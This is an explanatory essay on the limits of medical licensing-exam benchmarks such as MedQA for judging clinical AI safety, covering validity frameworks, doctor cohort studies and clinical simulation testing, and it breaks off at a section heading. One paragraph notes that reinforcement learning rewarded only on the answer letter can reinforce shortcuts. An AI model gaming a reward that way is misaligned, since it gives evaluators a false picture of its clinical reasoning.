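# What Exam-Style Benchmarks Can and Cannot Certify About Clinical AI Safety

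## What medical exams test and what it means for a test to be valid

Doctors must pass a medical licensing examination before a public authority lets them practise. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer questions from these examinations as well as or better than expert doctors, and developers use the questions as a standard measure of a model's medical knowledge. An exam-style benchmark is a fixed set of these questions, each with one answer marked as correct.

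Over decades, medical educators have learned to be careful about inferring from high written exam scores that a student is ready for patients. They distinguish what a candidate knows from what the candidate does with a patient, and they ask for evidence at each step between a test score and the decision based on it. High scores on exam-style benchmarks can lead people to make the same inference about a model.

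### The licensing examination

A licensing examination sets a minimum standard for medical practice. Its advocates argue that if only candidates who meet this standard may practise, the public can trust that a licensed doctor is capable of safe care, as Archer, Lynn and colleagues summarise in *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries* (2016). In the United States, state medical boards grant licences, and the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) has been their common test since 1992.

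The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) has three Steps, and USMLE's *Step exams* describes a different purpose for each. Step 1 covers the sciences basic to medicine. Step 2 CK (clinical knowledge) covers what a doctor needs to care for patients under supervision. Step 3 covers what a doctor needs for unsupervised practice, mostly with patients who are not in hospital. On a three-digit scale, the pass mark is 218 for Step 2 CK and 200 for Step 3, according to USMLE's *Examination Results and Scoring*. Since January 2022, Step 1 candidates have received only a pass or fail result.

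Nobody gets a licence on these scores alone. USMLE's *2026 bulletin information addendum* requires Step 3 candidates to hold a medical degree and to have passed the earlier Steps. On the path USMLE lays out for graduates of foreign schools, candidates take Step 3 after starting residency, the years of hospital training under senior colleagues. State boards also investigate complaints and discipline doctors after licensing them.

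The USMLE programme claims that its scores show more than whether a candidate meets a minimum standard. It reports that better results correlate with better patient outcomes. Archer and colleagues reviewed research published between 2005 and 2015 and found that licensing scores correlated with some patient outcomes and with rates of complaints. They found no evidence that the examinations cause the better care, and only 24 of the 73 papers in their final review contained any validity evidence.

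### MedQA

The most widely used exam-style benchmark, MedQA, began as a challenge for question-answering software. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) collected questions, all free to read online, from real licensing exams and mock tests in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The American part, which is what people usually mean by MedQA, has 12,723 questions, split at random into 10,178 for training, 1,272 for tuning and 1,273 for the final test. To stay within fair-use law, the team shuffled the answer options and deleted one wrong option from each question. That left four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

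*MED-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reprints a short example from the original version, in which the questions have more options. A 23-year-old woman in her 22nd week of pregnancy has had burning on urination since the day before, despite drinking more water and taking cranberry extract. She has no fever and no tenderness over the kidneys. The candidate must choose the best treatment from ampicillin, ceftriaxone, ciprofloxacin, doxycycline, nitrofurantoin or none of these. The answer marked correct is nitrofurantoin. To reach it, a candidate has to recognise a bladder infection and know which antibiotic suits a pregnant woman. But somebody has already asked about the pregnancy, taken her temperature, pressed on her back and written up the findings clearly before the question starts.

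Almost all the questions have this form. In a sample of 100 that Jin and colleagues checked, 98 described a patient and two asked for a bare fact. Some questions need two steps of inference. In one, a 57-year-old man has a wasted forearm with weak reflexes and a stiff leg on the same side. The candidate must infer that he has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerves that control muscles, and then pick a gene mutation that can cause it.

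A MedQA percentage does not convert into a USMLE score. Some of the questions come from mock tests, and each question is missing an option, which makes it a little easier to guess. MedQA also leaves out the part of Step 3 least like a quiz, the 13 computer-based case simulations that WordDisk's *USMLE Step 3* lists alongside the multiple-choice blocks. Jin and colleagues published no human score for comparison because, they said, the best students get nearly full marks while weak ones fail.

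### Where the scores stand in 2026

In 2020 the best system that Jin's team tried got 36.7% of the American test questions right. As of 16 April 2026, the top score on the leaderboard in Vals AI's *MedQA* was 96.5%, and 13 of the 95 models scored above 95%. The top model was o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. Several newer and generally stronger models scored lower, which suggests that the benchmark is no longer useful for ranking strong models. Vals AI no longer runs it on new releases.

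In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested fourteen models on MedQA and three other benchmarks in September 2026. They compared the models with humans using figures from earlier research.

| Benchmark | What the questions are | Best model | Human expert | Human pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | US licensing questions | 94.7% | 87% | 60% |
| MedMCQA | Indian medical entrance examinations, mostly single facts | 83.8% | 90% | 50% |
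| PubMedQA | Yes, no or maybe, from a research abstract | 81.6% | 78% | none given |
| MedBullets | Practice cases in the style of Steps 2 and 3 | 89.1% | none given | none given |

All fourteen models passed MedQA, including one small enough for a hospital to run on its own machines, which scored 91.9%. On the Indian questions, the best model scored below the experts. On MedBullets, the benchmark in the table most similar to MedQA, each model scored between 5.5 and 16.2 points lower than it did on MedQA. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that the claim of expert-level performance is firm only for the licensing questions. Neither their study nor the Vals AI leaderboard includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better on all four benchmarks.

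People who cite these scores tend to draw conclusions about clinical practice from exam results. Jin's team already called their questions a "demanding real-world scenario". Vals AI recommends a particular OpenAI model for "accuracy-sensitive use cases" beneath a chart of multiple-choice results. Zhang and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, put "emerging medical reasoning" in the title of a paper whose evidence is accuracy on multiple-choice questions, though they concede that the format is "a synthetic setting" and leaves out conversation and report writing. Specialists in evaluation have become more cautious. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes tests like MedQA as an early signal of a model's ability that is increasingly considered insufficient for judging whether the model is ready for clinical work.

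The Microsoft team raised their model's score by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a language model writes an answer, receives a numerical reward, and is adjusted so that answers with higher rewards become more likely. When a program determines the reward by checking the answer against a known key, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Multiple-choice exams suit this method because a program can easily check whether the model chose the right letter. But if the reward depends only on the letter, training reinforces a shortcut that happens to produce the right letter as much as it reinforces sound clinical reasoning.

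### Miller's pyramid

In *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance* (1990), the American educator George Miller objected that medical schools tested what students knew and neglected how they would behave with a patient. He proposed a pyramid with four levels, from bottom to top: *knows*, *knows how*, *shows how*, and *does*.

Witheridge, Ferns and Scott-Smith (2019), in *Revisiting Miller's pyramid in medical education*, match the usual examinations to the levels of the pyramid. Traditional multiple-choice questions test *knows*. Essays, problem-solving exercises and longer multiple-choice questions built around a case test *knows how*. For *shows how*, schools use simulations and, above all, the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). In an OSCE, candidates move through timed stations, where they take a history from an actor or examine a patient while an examiner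 marks them on a checklist. Only direct observation in a real clinic tests *does*.

MedQA belongs on the lower half of Miller's pyramid. Its two-step questions require more than recall, so most of the test fits reasonably at the *knows how* level. But answering them doesn't show whether a model can take a history, because the question supplies the history.

The pyramid's reasoning about tests has weak points. In *Work based assessment*, Norcini (2003) calls it a sensible but unproved assumption that watching doctors at work reveals their routine performance much better than testing them does. Witheridge and colleagues object that an examiner at an OSCE station sees behaviour and has to guess at the thinking behind it, so a student can reach the right diagnosis by bad reasoning and lose no marks. (The OSCE also has a mixed measurement record.) Their objection applies at least as strongly to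 multiple-choice exams, which record only the letter chosen.

With the levels in view it is easier to keep apart four things that talk of a "medically capable" model runs together. *Knowledge* is having the facts and being able to apply them to a written case, which takes in Miller's two lower levels. *Clinical competence* is the ability to carry out a clinical task under test conditions, at the level of *shows how*. *Performance in use* is what happens when real people rely on the system. *Safety*, in the sense that matters for patients, is how rarely that reliance ends in avoidable harm. The harm may come from a wrong recommendation, an error of commission, or from silence about something the patient needed, an error of omission. (Usage varies: Norcini attaches the word "competence" to *knows how* and "performance" to *shows how*.)

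The example of the pregnant woman with burning pain illustrates all four concepts. A model shows knowledge by picking nitrofurantoin from the list. It shows competence by asking a woman who mentions only the burning whether she might be pregnant and whether she has a fever, which could mean that the infection has reached a kidney. Performance in use depends on what she actually types, how she interprets the reply, and whether she then sees a doctor. Measuring safety would require counting, over thousands of such exchanges, the kidney infections that went untreated and the pregnancies harmed by drugs. A model could do well on knowledge and badly on safety. A system that knew little but sent every doubtful case to a doctor might do little harm, though it would waste a good deal of doctors' time.

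Even human doctors are hard to assess by counting harms. Norcini notes that several people share responsibility for what happens to a patient, some patients are sicker than others, doctors see different mixes of cases, and a sound estimate needs large numbers. For these reasons, assessors often measure the process of care instead, such as whether a doctor regularly checks the blood sugar control of patients with diabetes. This is fairer to the doctor, but a doctor can order every check without acting on the results. Anyone who evaluates a medical chatbot faces all these difficulties, plus the possibility that the patient may ignore its advice.

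### Kane's validity argument

Miller's pyramid shows what level of competence a test measures, but it doesn't show how to get from a score to a decision about practice. For that, medical educators now use a scheme by the measurement theorist Michael Kane, which Cook and Hatala (2016) explain for clinicians in *Validation of educational assessments*. They start from the principle that validity belongs to a particular use of a score rather than to the test itself. They compare the blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), which is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening healthy men, because it leads to needless biopsies and to treatment that often does the patient no good, but they still find it useful for monitoring a cancer they have already diagnosed and treated.

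Kane divides the reasoning from a test performance to a decision into four inferences, each of which can fail independently. *Scoring* goes from what the candidate did to a mark. *Generalisation* goes from the mark on these questions to the mark the candidate would get across the whole field that the test samples. *Extrapolation* goes from performance on the test to performance in real life, and the *decision* goes from real-life performance to an action such as granting a licence. Cook and Hatala advise anyone who relies on a test to write these assumptions down beforehand, find the weakest, and concentrate on it. They add that plenty of evidence for one inference does not make up for a lack of evidence for another.

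The argument "this model scores 95% on MedQA, so it is safe to advise patients" depends on all four inferences.

To trust the scoring, one needs to know that the answer key is right and that the marking program reads the model's answers correctly. Scoring can go badly wrong. Vals AI lists Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, at 43.3% on MedQA, while Nananukul and Kejriwal measured 89.9%. They used different selections of questions, but that cannot plausibly explain a gap of more than 46 points, so the prompts, the way the model was run or the reading of its answers must have differed. Another model on the Vals AI list scored 2.65%, far below what blind guessing would earn, and the company notes that the model struggled to answer in the required format. The answer key may also contain errors. Nananukul and Kejriwal found 107 questions across their four benchmarks that all twelve of their main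 models missed. Some of these are presumably hard, and some may have the wrong answer marked as right.

Evidence for generalisation would be a similar score on other questions of the same kind, preferably unpublished ones. Chance is a small worry on a test of 1,273 questions. The 95% confidence interval around the best score in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study runs from 93.3% to 95.8%. The drop in scores on MedBullets is a bigger worry, because those questions also imitate the American licensing examination. MedQA has been public since 2020, and Vals AI acknowledges that developers may have trained their models on it.

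Extrapolation needs evidence that models with higher exam scores do better with real patients, or at least in realistic consultations. Some such evidence exists for doctors, but it can't simply be applied to models, because Cook and Hatala warn that validity evidence strictly holds only for the purpose, setting and group of people in which it was collected. A student who scores well on Step 2 CK has usually spent years on hospital wards, learning many things that the exam does not test. The student's score is partly a sign of that other learning. A model can reach the same score without it, so the score does not indicate the same abilities. Ahmed Alaa and colleagues make a related demand for construct validity in medical benchmarks, meaning the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

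Finally, the decision needs evidence about consequences, including how often the advice leads to harm compared with a visit to a doctor, a web search, or no advice at all. A percentage score doesn't provide this evidence, because it counts all mistakes equally. A model that scores 95% on the MedQA test set has missed about 64 questions, and its score would be the same whether those questions concerned gene mutations or patients who needed an ambulance. Developers of examinations for people often find this inference the hardest to support. In *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool*, a study of a test for surgical staff who set up operating robots, the evidence is fairly good for scoring and generalisation, partial for extrapolation, and least developed for decisions. The study concludes that the test is fit for giving trainees feedback but does not yet justify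 accrediting anybody.

Even a good record in practice may not settle whether to allow unsupervised work. In *Entrustment Decision Making*, Ten Cate, Carraccio and colleagues (2021) propose adding a fifth level, *trusted*, to the top of Miller's pyramid. They argue that supervisors who let a trainee work alone accept a risk to patients, and must judge whether the trainee has enough experience to act well in unexpected situations. A supervisor makes that judgment about a young doctor after watching them work, and a state board can later take away the doctor's licence, whereas the model with 95% on MedQA has only taken a written test.

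## Cohort studies linking doctors' exam scores to patient care

Patients of doctors with high exam scores are slightly less likely to die in hospital than patients of doctors with low scores. This evidence comes from cohort studies, in which researchers compare a group of doctors' past exam scores with what later happened to their patients or their careers. These studies are the best support there is for the extrapolation step in Kane's scheme, at least in humans. But researchers don't assign exam scores at random, so a cohort study cannot show by itself that the knowledge reflected in higher scores caused the lower death rate.

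### Deaths in hospital

Norcini, Boulet and colleagues (2014), in *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care*, studied 60,958 Pennsylvania hospital stays for heart attacks and congestive heart failure from 2003 to 2009. The patients were under 2,525 attending physicians (the doctors formally in charge of their care) who had studied medicine abroad. After adjustment for how ill the patients were and for characteristics of the doctors and hospitals, each extra point on Step 2 CK was associated with 0.2% fewer deaths before discharge. The standard deviation of the scores, a measure of their spread, was roughly 20 points, so patients whose doctor scored one standard deviation higher had about 4% lower mortality. This is 4% of the original risk, which is much less than four percentage points.

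Norcini and other colleagues studied Pennsylvania again in 2024, this time including American graduates, and found that the odds of death were 5.5% lower for each standard deviation increase in a doctor's average score across the three Steps. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same records in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, so their result checks the method but does not independently confirm the finding. Their multilevel model groups patients by doctor and doctors by hospital, which let them estimate how much of the variation in deaths lies at each level.

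The reanalysis covers 150,907 patients, 1,744 doctors and 170 hospitals between 2017 and 2019. The patients had heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, strokes or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and about 2.7% of them died in hospital. The team adjusted for the patient's age, race, condition, other illnesses and number of hospital visits, for the doctor's sex, country of training and caseload, and for the hospital's caseload. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with an odds ratio for in-hospital death of 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.99). Because few patients died, 6% lower odds is almost the same as 6% lower risk, or about 1.6 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

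Differences between doctors accounted for about 5% of the variation in patients' likelihood of death, and differences between hospitals for 12%. Licensing exam scores explain little of the variation between doctors. In the final model, the remaining variance between doctors is 0.20 on the log-odds scale, while the exam score's coefficient of 0.06 per standard deviation accounts for a variance of about 0.06², or 0.0036. That is roughly 2% of the variance between doctors, or about 6% at the favourable end of the confidence interval.

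The strongest study in this group concerns a later exam, the written certification exam that American internal medicine specialists can take after residency, set by the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM). *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) covers 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, doctors who specialise in hospital care, and 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people. The median patient was 79, and 3.5% died within seven days. Seven-day mortality was 8.0% lower among patients of doctors in the top quarter of exam scores than among patients of doctors in the bottom quarter (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%). Patients of the top-quarter doctors were also 9.3% less likely to be readmitted within seven days, but 30-day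 readmissions did not differ.

A 30-bed ward that is always full, with the study's average stay of 3.6 days, would treat about 3,000 patients a year, of whom about 105 would die within a week of admission. Replacing bottom-quarter doctors with top-quarter doctors would be associated with about eight fewer of these deaths a year, with a confidence interval of three to 14. This is about one death in 360 admissions, a tiny difference per patient but one that would still matter to a hospital manager.

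The ABIM has since found a similar result with a different kind of test. Its Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment sends doctors up to 30 open-book questions every three months. In a study of more than 4,000 hospitalists and 260,000 hospital stays, ABIM (2025) reported that seven-day mortality was 8% lower among patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter than among patients of those in the bottom quarter, a difference of 4.1 deaths per 1,000 stays. These stays took place in the two years before the doctors started the assessment, so the result shows that higher scores were associated with better earlier outcomes, not that they predict later ones.

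### Quality of practice and professional sanctions

Deaths are a crude measure of care, and most medical care happens outside hospitals. Wenghofer and colleagues (2009) found that Canadian doctors' scores on the national qualifying examinations predicted the quality of care that fellow doctors later found when they assessed their practices, with higher scores predicting better care. Almanac's *Low-value Services and Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment Performance* (2026) summarises a study of general internists that Vandergrift, Landon and colleagues reported in July 2026. Internists who scored higher in their first year on the ABIM's open-book assessment used fewer low-value services, meaning tests and treatments that bring the patient little benefit.

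The largest effects in this literature concern sanctions against doctors. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* (Wakeford, Ludka and colleagues, 2018) matched results in two postgraduate examinations to the public register of the General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses British doctors and can warn them, restrict their practice, suspend them or strike them off. The examinations were the MRCGP for general practitioners and the MRCP(UK) for hospital physicians, both of which combine multiple-choice papers with a practical examination. The study included first-attempt marks for 27,561 doctors on the MRCGP's written paper and for 37,358 on the first written paper of the MRCP(UK). Between 1% and 1.5% of the doctors who sat each paper received a sanction between 2008 and 2017.

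Across the written and practical exams, doctors with sanctions had scored on average about two-thirds of a standard deviation below other doctors. A doctor at the 2.5th percentile of marks had about 12 times the odds of a sanction of a doctor at the 97.5th. This often-quoted figure needs two qualifications.

For the first MRCP(UK) paper, the unadjusted sanction ratio between the lowest and highest scorers is 10.9, which makes no allowance for other differences between doctors. When Wakeford and colleagues adjusted for sex, ethnicity, country of qualification and length of career, the coefficient shrank, which implies a ratio of about 4.5. Sanctions are also rare, even among very low scorers. On the unadjusted figures, about 3% of the doctors at the bottom of that paper received one, compared with about 0.3% at the top. In a randomly chosen pair of one sanctioned and one unsanctioned doctor,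 the sanctioned doctor has the lower written mark about two times in three.

Wakeford and colleagues also found that the log-odds of a sanction fell in a straight line as marks rose, with no mark above which the risk stopped falling. They take this as evidence against the idea of a few "bad apples" below some threshold of competence, and as a reason to see pass marks as an administrative convenience. Their explanation is that a doctor meets problems of very different difficulty, and each increase in ability lets the doctor handle a few more of them. Sanctioned doctors sat their first MRCP(UK) paper a median of 4.6 years before their first sanction, so stress from an investigation can't explain most of their low marks.

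### Confounding

Exam scores and patient outcomes can be correlated without either affecting the other if a third factor improves both. Statisticians call this confounding, and the obvious candidate for the third factor here is the doctor's job. American residency programmes choose applicants partly by their USMLE scores, so high scorers tend to get better training and then posts in better hospitals with better nurses and specialists, all of which benefit patients. Archer and colleagues raise this objection to the licensing studies and add that no country has introduced a licensing examination in a way that allowed comparison with a control group.

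In The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024), a medical education blogger bluntly criticizes the 2024 Pennsylvania study point by point. He guesses that college chemistry grades, or average income where the doctor was born, would have predicted patient deaths just as well. He also notes that in the study's own model, having a female doctor was associated with 18% lower odds of death, compared with 5% lower odds for a one-standard-deviation increase in exam score. He suspects that the adjustments failed to remove differences between doctors' patients. Using the same records, Abulela and colleagues similarly found that a foreign medical degree was associated with 17% lower odds of death, about three times the effect of the score. These associations could reflect real differences in care. If they don't, there is little reason to trust the smaller exam-score estimates from the same models.

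Gray's study answers part of this. It uses hospital fixed effects to compare doctors within the same hospital, which removes the influence of anything all of a hospital's patients share, such as nursing, equipment and access to specialists. The association remained after this adjustment. The study also covers hospitalists, whom the 2024 Pennsylvania study left out, an omission that particularly annoyed the Sheriff of Sodium. However, the method can't remove differences between the doctors themselves, who may have trained at residency programmes of very different quality.

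The objection he calls the "biggie" is that a hospital patient has many doctors, while the records credit the outcome to one. *Decoupling the United States Medical Licensing Examinations (USMLEs) From the Medical Curriculum* (Liu, Chachad and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection. It describes hospital work fairly, but it is weaker than it looks. If the records often credit the wrong doctor, and do so regardless of exam scores, the errors make a real association harder to detect but don't create a false one. Selective errors could create a false association, for instance if hospitals routinely gave the sickest patients to particular doctors.

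Much of this research comes from the organisations that run the exams. Candidates' fees paid for the 2024 study, and Gray works for the ABIM. This doesn't make the results wrong, and effects of 4% to 8% are small enough that they seem unlikely to have been invented. But the data behind the reanalysis are not available to outsiders, so they can't check whether the effect persists under different adjustments. An effect this small could easily depend on which adjustments are used.

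### Range restriction

Confounding may make exam scores look more useful than they are, but range restriction has the opposite effect. Candidates who fail the licensing examination never treat patients on their own, so researchers see only the upper part of the range of scores. This reduced variation weakens the correlation between scores and anything else.

In an invented example, eight candidates sit an exam with a pass mark of 70. All eight go on to practise, including any who fail, and each receives a rating out of ten for quality of care.

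| Exam mark | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of care | 3 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 10 |

Across all eight doctors, the correlation between mark and quality is 0.75, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Among the four who passed, it is 0.49. A researcher who could study only the licensed doctors would conclude that the exam was a mediocre predictor, even though five extra marks go with one extra point of quality on average in both groups.

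Abulela and colleagues therefore think that their 6% understates the true association. Wakeford and colleagues faced the same problem with the MRCP(UK), because only doctors who pass the first paper can sit the later parts. Among the 20,299 doctors who had sat all three parts, the mark on the first paper did not help predict sanctions once the other two marks were known (odds ratio 1.01 per standard deviation). When they used a statistical model to estimate the missing marks of doctors who had not sat every part, the odds ratio fell to 0.81. The first paper's mark added little in the original analysis partly because the two written papers test similar things, and the 0.81 is only as reliable as the estimated marks. Still, the change is a reason not to treat a weak correlation among doctors who passed an exam as proof that the exam is useless.

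One bias probably makes the link between doctors' exam scores and patient care look stronger than it is, another probably makes it look weaker, and nobody knows which effect is larger. It seems reasonable to believe that doctors who do better on written exams give somewhat better care, and that the exams capture a small part of the difference between good and bad doctors.

### What comes with a doctor's score and not with a model's

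Range restriction applies to training as well as exam marks. All the doctors in the American studies had trained on the wards, so the studies can't show what that training contributes to patients' outcomes. They show only how outcomes differ between higher and lower scorers who had the training.

Even a perfectly established association between doctors' exam scores and patient care would support at most a comparison between one language model and another. It would not show how either compares with a doctor. A model with a high exam score is like someone who has memorised the rules of the road but never sat in a car. Marks on the written test may well predict accidents a little among licensed drivers, but that doesn't mean this person would drive as well as the best of them.

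The comparison between models has its own difficulty. In the simplest case, the association that a cohort study measures has two parts:

observed effect of score = effect of knowledge + (effect of a companion trait × how much that trait rises with the score)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each standard deviation of a doctor's conscientiousness lowers the log-odds of a patient's death by 0.10, and that conscientiousness rises by 0.4 standard deviations for each standard deviation of exam score. Conscientiousness would then account for 0.04 of the observed 0.06 reduction in log-odds per standard deviation of exam score, and knowledge for the other 0.02. This split hardly matters to a doctor's employer, since the score is a sign of both, but it matters a great deal for a model, because developers can raise a model's score without making it any more careful with patients.

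Conscientiousness is a plausible explanation for the link between exam scores and patient care. Multiple-choice scores predict GMC sanctions, even though those sanctions largely concern conduct and trust, which the exams don't test. Wakeford and colleagues suggest that the care and concern that make doctors study hard are probably the same traits that make them behave well. Passing these exams takes years of study, and someone who puts in that work may also go back to check on a patient before leaving. The open-book ABIM test may reflect a similar trait, since doctors who bother to look up an answer for a quiz may also bother to look one up for a patient. A model's score gives no such evidence about its character, if a model can be said to have one.

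All doctors also have abilities and incentives that vary little with their exam scores. They can press on an abdomen and smell ketones on a patient's breath. They have an adult's ordinary social understanding, so they usually notice when a patient says that everything is fine and plainly doesn't mean it. They can also lose their registration. By January 2017, the GMC had sanctioned 6,158 of the 380,583 doctors on its register during the years that Wakeford and colleagues studied. A model's developer may have reasons to fear a scandal, but that is a different incentive and acts on different people.

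A model's exam score may also correlate with its other abilities. Developers who make a model better at exam questions often make it better at following instructions and holding a conversation at the same time, so higher-scoring models could be safer. Only tests of models could establish this, though, because the cohort studies covered doctors.

### The case that knowledge itself improves care

Bruce Landon, a co-author of Gray's study, thinks the association is causal. In ABIM's *Certification exam scores for new doctors are associated with fewer deaths*, he says the exams are "measuring knowledge that directly translates into improved outcomes for patients". If he is right, part of the inference also applies to a model, because knowledge is what a high-scoring model and a high-scoring doctor have in common. Archer's point about licensing does not rule this out, since a new exam might fail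 to improve care even if knowing more medicine improves it.

The best argument for Landon's view is a comparison in his own study. At the end of residency, supervisors rate each trainee on "milestones", which cover knowledge as well as skills such as communication and professionalism. Gray and colleagues found that these ratings predicted none of the patient outcomes. Patients of doctors with high overall ratings had a seven-day mortality 2.7% higher than patients of doctors with low ratings, a difference that chance could easily explain. If general diligence explained the link between exams and survival, supervisors who had worked with these doctors for years would probably have noticed that diligence, and their ratings would predict survival too.

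*Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* links supervisors' ratings for professionalism and communication to how primary care patients judged the same doctors in their first year of independent work. The ratings are therefore not too lenient or careless to predict anything, but what they measure doesn't seem to be what keeps a 79-year-old alive during the first week in hospital. This evidence is only suggestive, because the confidence interval around the supervisors' ratings includes a 5% reduction in deaths.

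The timing of the deaths is also roughly what one would expect if better decisions in the first days saved people who then stayed alive. Patients of doctors in the top quarter had about 2.8 fewer deaths per 1,000 at seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter, and about 3.1 fewer at 30 days, although the 30-day estimate is imprecise. The relative advantage shrinks from 8.0% to 3.5% over that period because total deaths rise from 3.5% to 8.8% of patients while the absolute gap stays about the same. The finding on low-value services also suggests that knowledge matters, since a doctor has to know that a test is useless in order to leave it out.

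Even if the whole association is causal, it is small. In the imagined ward, one additional fatal oversight in every 360 patients would cancel the advantage of top-quarter over bottom-quarter doctors, and a model that lacks clinical experience might make such oversights for reasons unrelated to its knowledge. A low exam score would be a good reason to keep a model away from patients, but other reasons could remain even if its score were high.

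The doctors in these studies could also examine the patient, order a test and change the plan the next morning. Gray's top scorers called in specialists 2.4% more often than the bottom scorers, so some of their advantage may have come from knowing when to ask for help. A hospital doctor who consults a high-scoring model keeps nearly all of these safeguards, but a patient who uses it alone at home has none of them and gets only the knowledge that the conversation happens to bring out.

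## Written exams compared with tests of clinical performance

Since the 1960s, medical educators have tried to test candidates in ways that are closer to a doctor's work than a written paper. They first simulated patients in print, and later trained people to play them. Some of these tests picked up weaknesses that multiple-choice papers miss, but many were less reliable than those papers, and a few gave trainees higher marks than experts. *Performance Assessment*, an online page of teaching notes, lists eight lessons that the assessment researchers Swanson, Norman and Linn drew from this history in 1995. Most are warnings. One is that even a very realistic test is still a simulation, and candidates do not behave in it as they would at work.

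### Patient management problems

Educators called the printed simulations patient management problems. *Assessment in the context of problem-based learning* describes how a candidate read a patient's first complaint and then worked through the case step by step to a solution. Each action carried a score, and examiners took the total as a measure of clinical reasoning.

Candidates of intermediate experience outscored experts on this format, even though it seems clearly better than a question in which somebody has already taken the history. *A history of assessment in medical education* (Schuwirth and van der Vleuten, 2020) uses this finding as an example of evidence against a test's construct validity, since people who are better at medical problem solving should score higher on a test of it.

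The problem came from adding up credit for every useful step. Suppose a case offers 20 such steps, each worth one mark. A trainee takes 16 of them before deciding that the patient has a blood clot in the lung. A consultant recognises the clot after eight and starts treatment sooner. The trainee scores 80% and the consultant 40%.

A better marking scheme was hard to find because experts took different routes through the same case and disagreed about how much credit each decision deserved. *Strategies in comparison of methods for scoring patient management problems* reports a trial of nine schemes on 16 problems from a certifying examination, with 4,590 first-time candidates. One scheme rewarded efficiency, and another used a scoring key derived from experts. Scores from all nine correlated highly with one another and with the candidates' multiple-choice marks, but only moderately with programme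 directors' ratings of the candidates' competence.

An elaborate simulation ranked candidates much as a multiple-choice paper did. Van der Vleuten, Schuwirth and colleagues (2010) conclude in *The assessment of professional competence* that these costly exercises added little beyond short written cases that ask only for the critical decision. Written certifying examinations in the United States and Canada moved to short cases after examiners had tried more lifelike formats, and most MedQA questions take the same form.

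Multiple choice questions and patient management problems were both paper tests. Norcini, Swanson and colleagues (1985), in *Reliability, validity and efficiency of multiple choice question and patient management problem*, noted that examiners relied heavily on such tests even though they lacked face validity, meaning that they do not look much like the work they are supposed to measure.

### Cueing

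Patient management problems, like multiple-choice questions, were flawed because they printed the options. Listed options can help a candidate who would not have produced the answer unaided, an effect called cueing. A candidate who would never have thought of nitrofurantoin for a pregnant woman with a bladder infection may still recognise it in a list of antibiotics. *Use of Standardized Patients in Clinical Assessments* (Vu and Barrows, 1994) cites experiments in which candidates gathered more information from a simulated patient on paper than when they had to think of the questions themselves.

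However, Schuwirth and van der Vleuten report extremely high correlations between open-ended and multiple-choice versions of similar questions. The two findings are compatible. If the answer options raised every candidate's mark by 15 points, the ranking would not change and the formats would correlate perfectly, but a candidate who would score 70% without the options would score 85% with them.

An examination board can raise the pass mark to allow for points that candidates gain from seeing the answer options. Those points matter more for a language model, because people cite a score of 95% as a measure of what the model can do and not just of where it ranks. To use the score that way, they would need to know how many of the points came from the options.

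### Case specificity

Candidates' marks on one patient management problem hardly predicted their marks on the next, with a correlation between cases of only about 0.1 to 0.2. Researchers found the same pattern in nearly every kind of clinical test and called it case specificity, or content specificity. It holds between cases from the same specialty and, Vu and Barrows report, even between patients who have the same disease but different complaints. Norman, Muzzin and colleagues, in *Simulation in health sciences education*, expected it to persist in very realistic computer simulations too, because it seems to be a feature of how doctors solve problems in real clinics. Clinical reasoning depends heavily on what the doctor knows about the particular problem, so a small set of cases cannot represent the rest.

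Examiners express the consequence as reliability, the degree to which candidates' scores would come out the same on another set of cases. It runs from 0 to 1, and 0.80 is a common target when careers depend on the result. The correlation between single cases is the reliability of a one-case test. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of a longer one:

reliability of k cases = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

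Here r is the reliability of one case. If r is 0.10, a test with 36 cases has a reliability of 3.6 / (1 + 3.5), which is 0.80.

| Number of cases | Reliability if r = 0.10 | Reliability if r = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 36 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

At ten minutes a case, 36 cases take six hours. Written tests avoid this problem by asking many short questions. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) allows a direct comparison of the two formats in the Canadian licensing examination of the 1990s. The written part included about 450 multiple-choice questions with a combined reliability of 0.91, while the clinical part, an OSCE with 20 cases, reached 0.77. The formula implies that a single question had a reliability of only about 0.02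 and a single OSCE case about 0.14, so the written part was more reliable because it had so many more questions. The OSCE would have needed about 60 cases to match it.

The best argument for written tests is that they sample a wide range of cases, and this also applies to benchmarks. MedQA's 1,273 test questions are a large sample of medicine, or at least of the part that written questions can cover. If models' performance varies from case to case as doctors' does, a demonstration in which a model handles one simulated patient very well is very weak evidence about how it will handle the next.

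### The OSCE and its checklists

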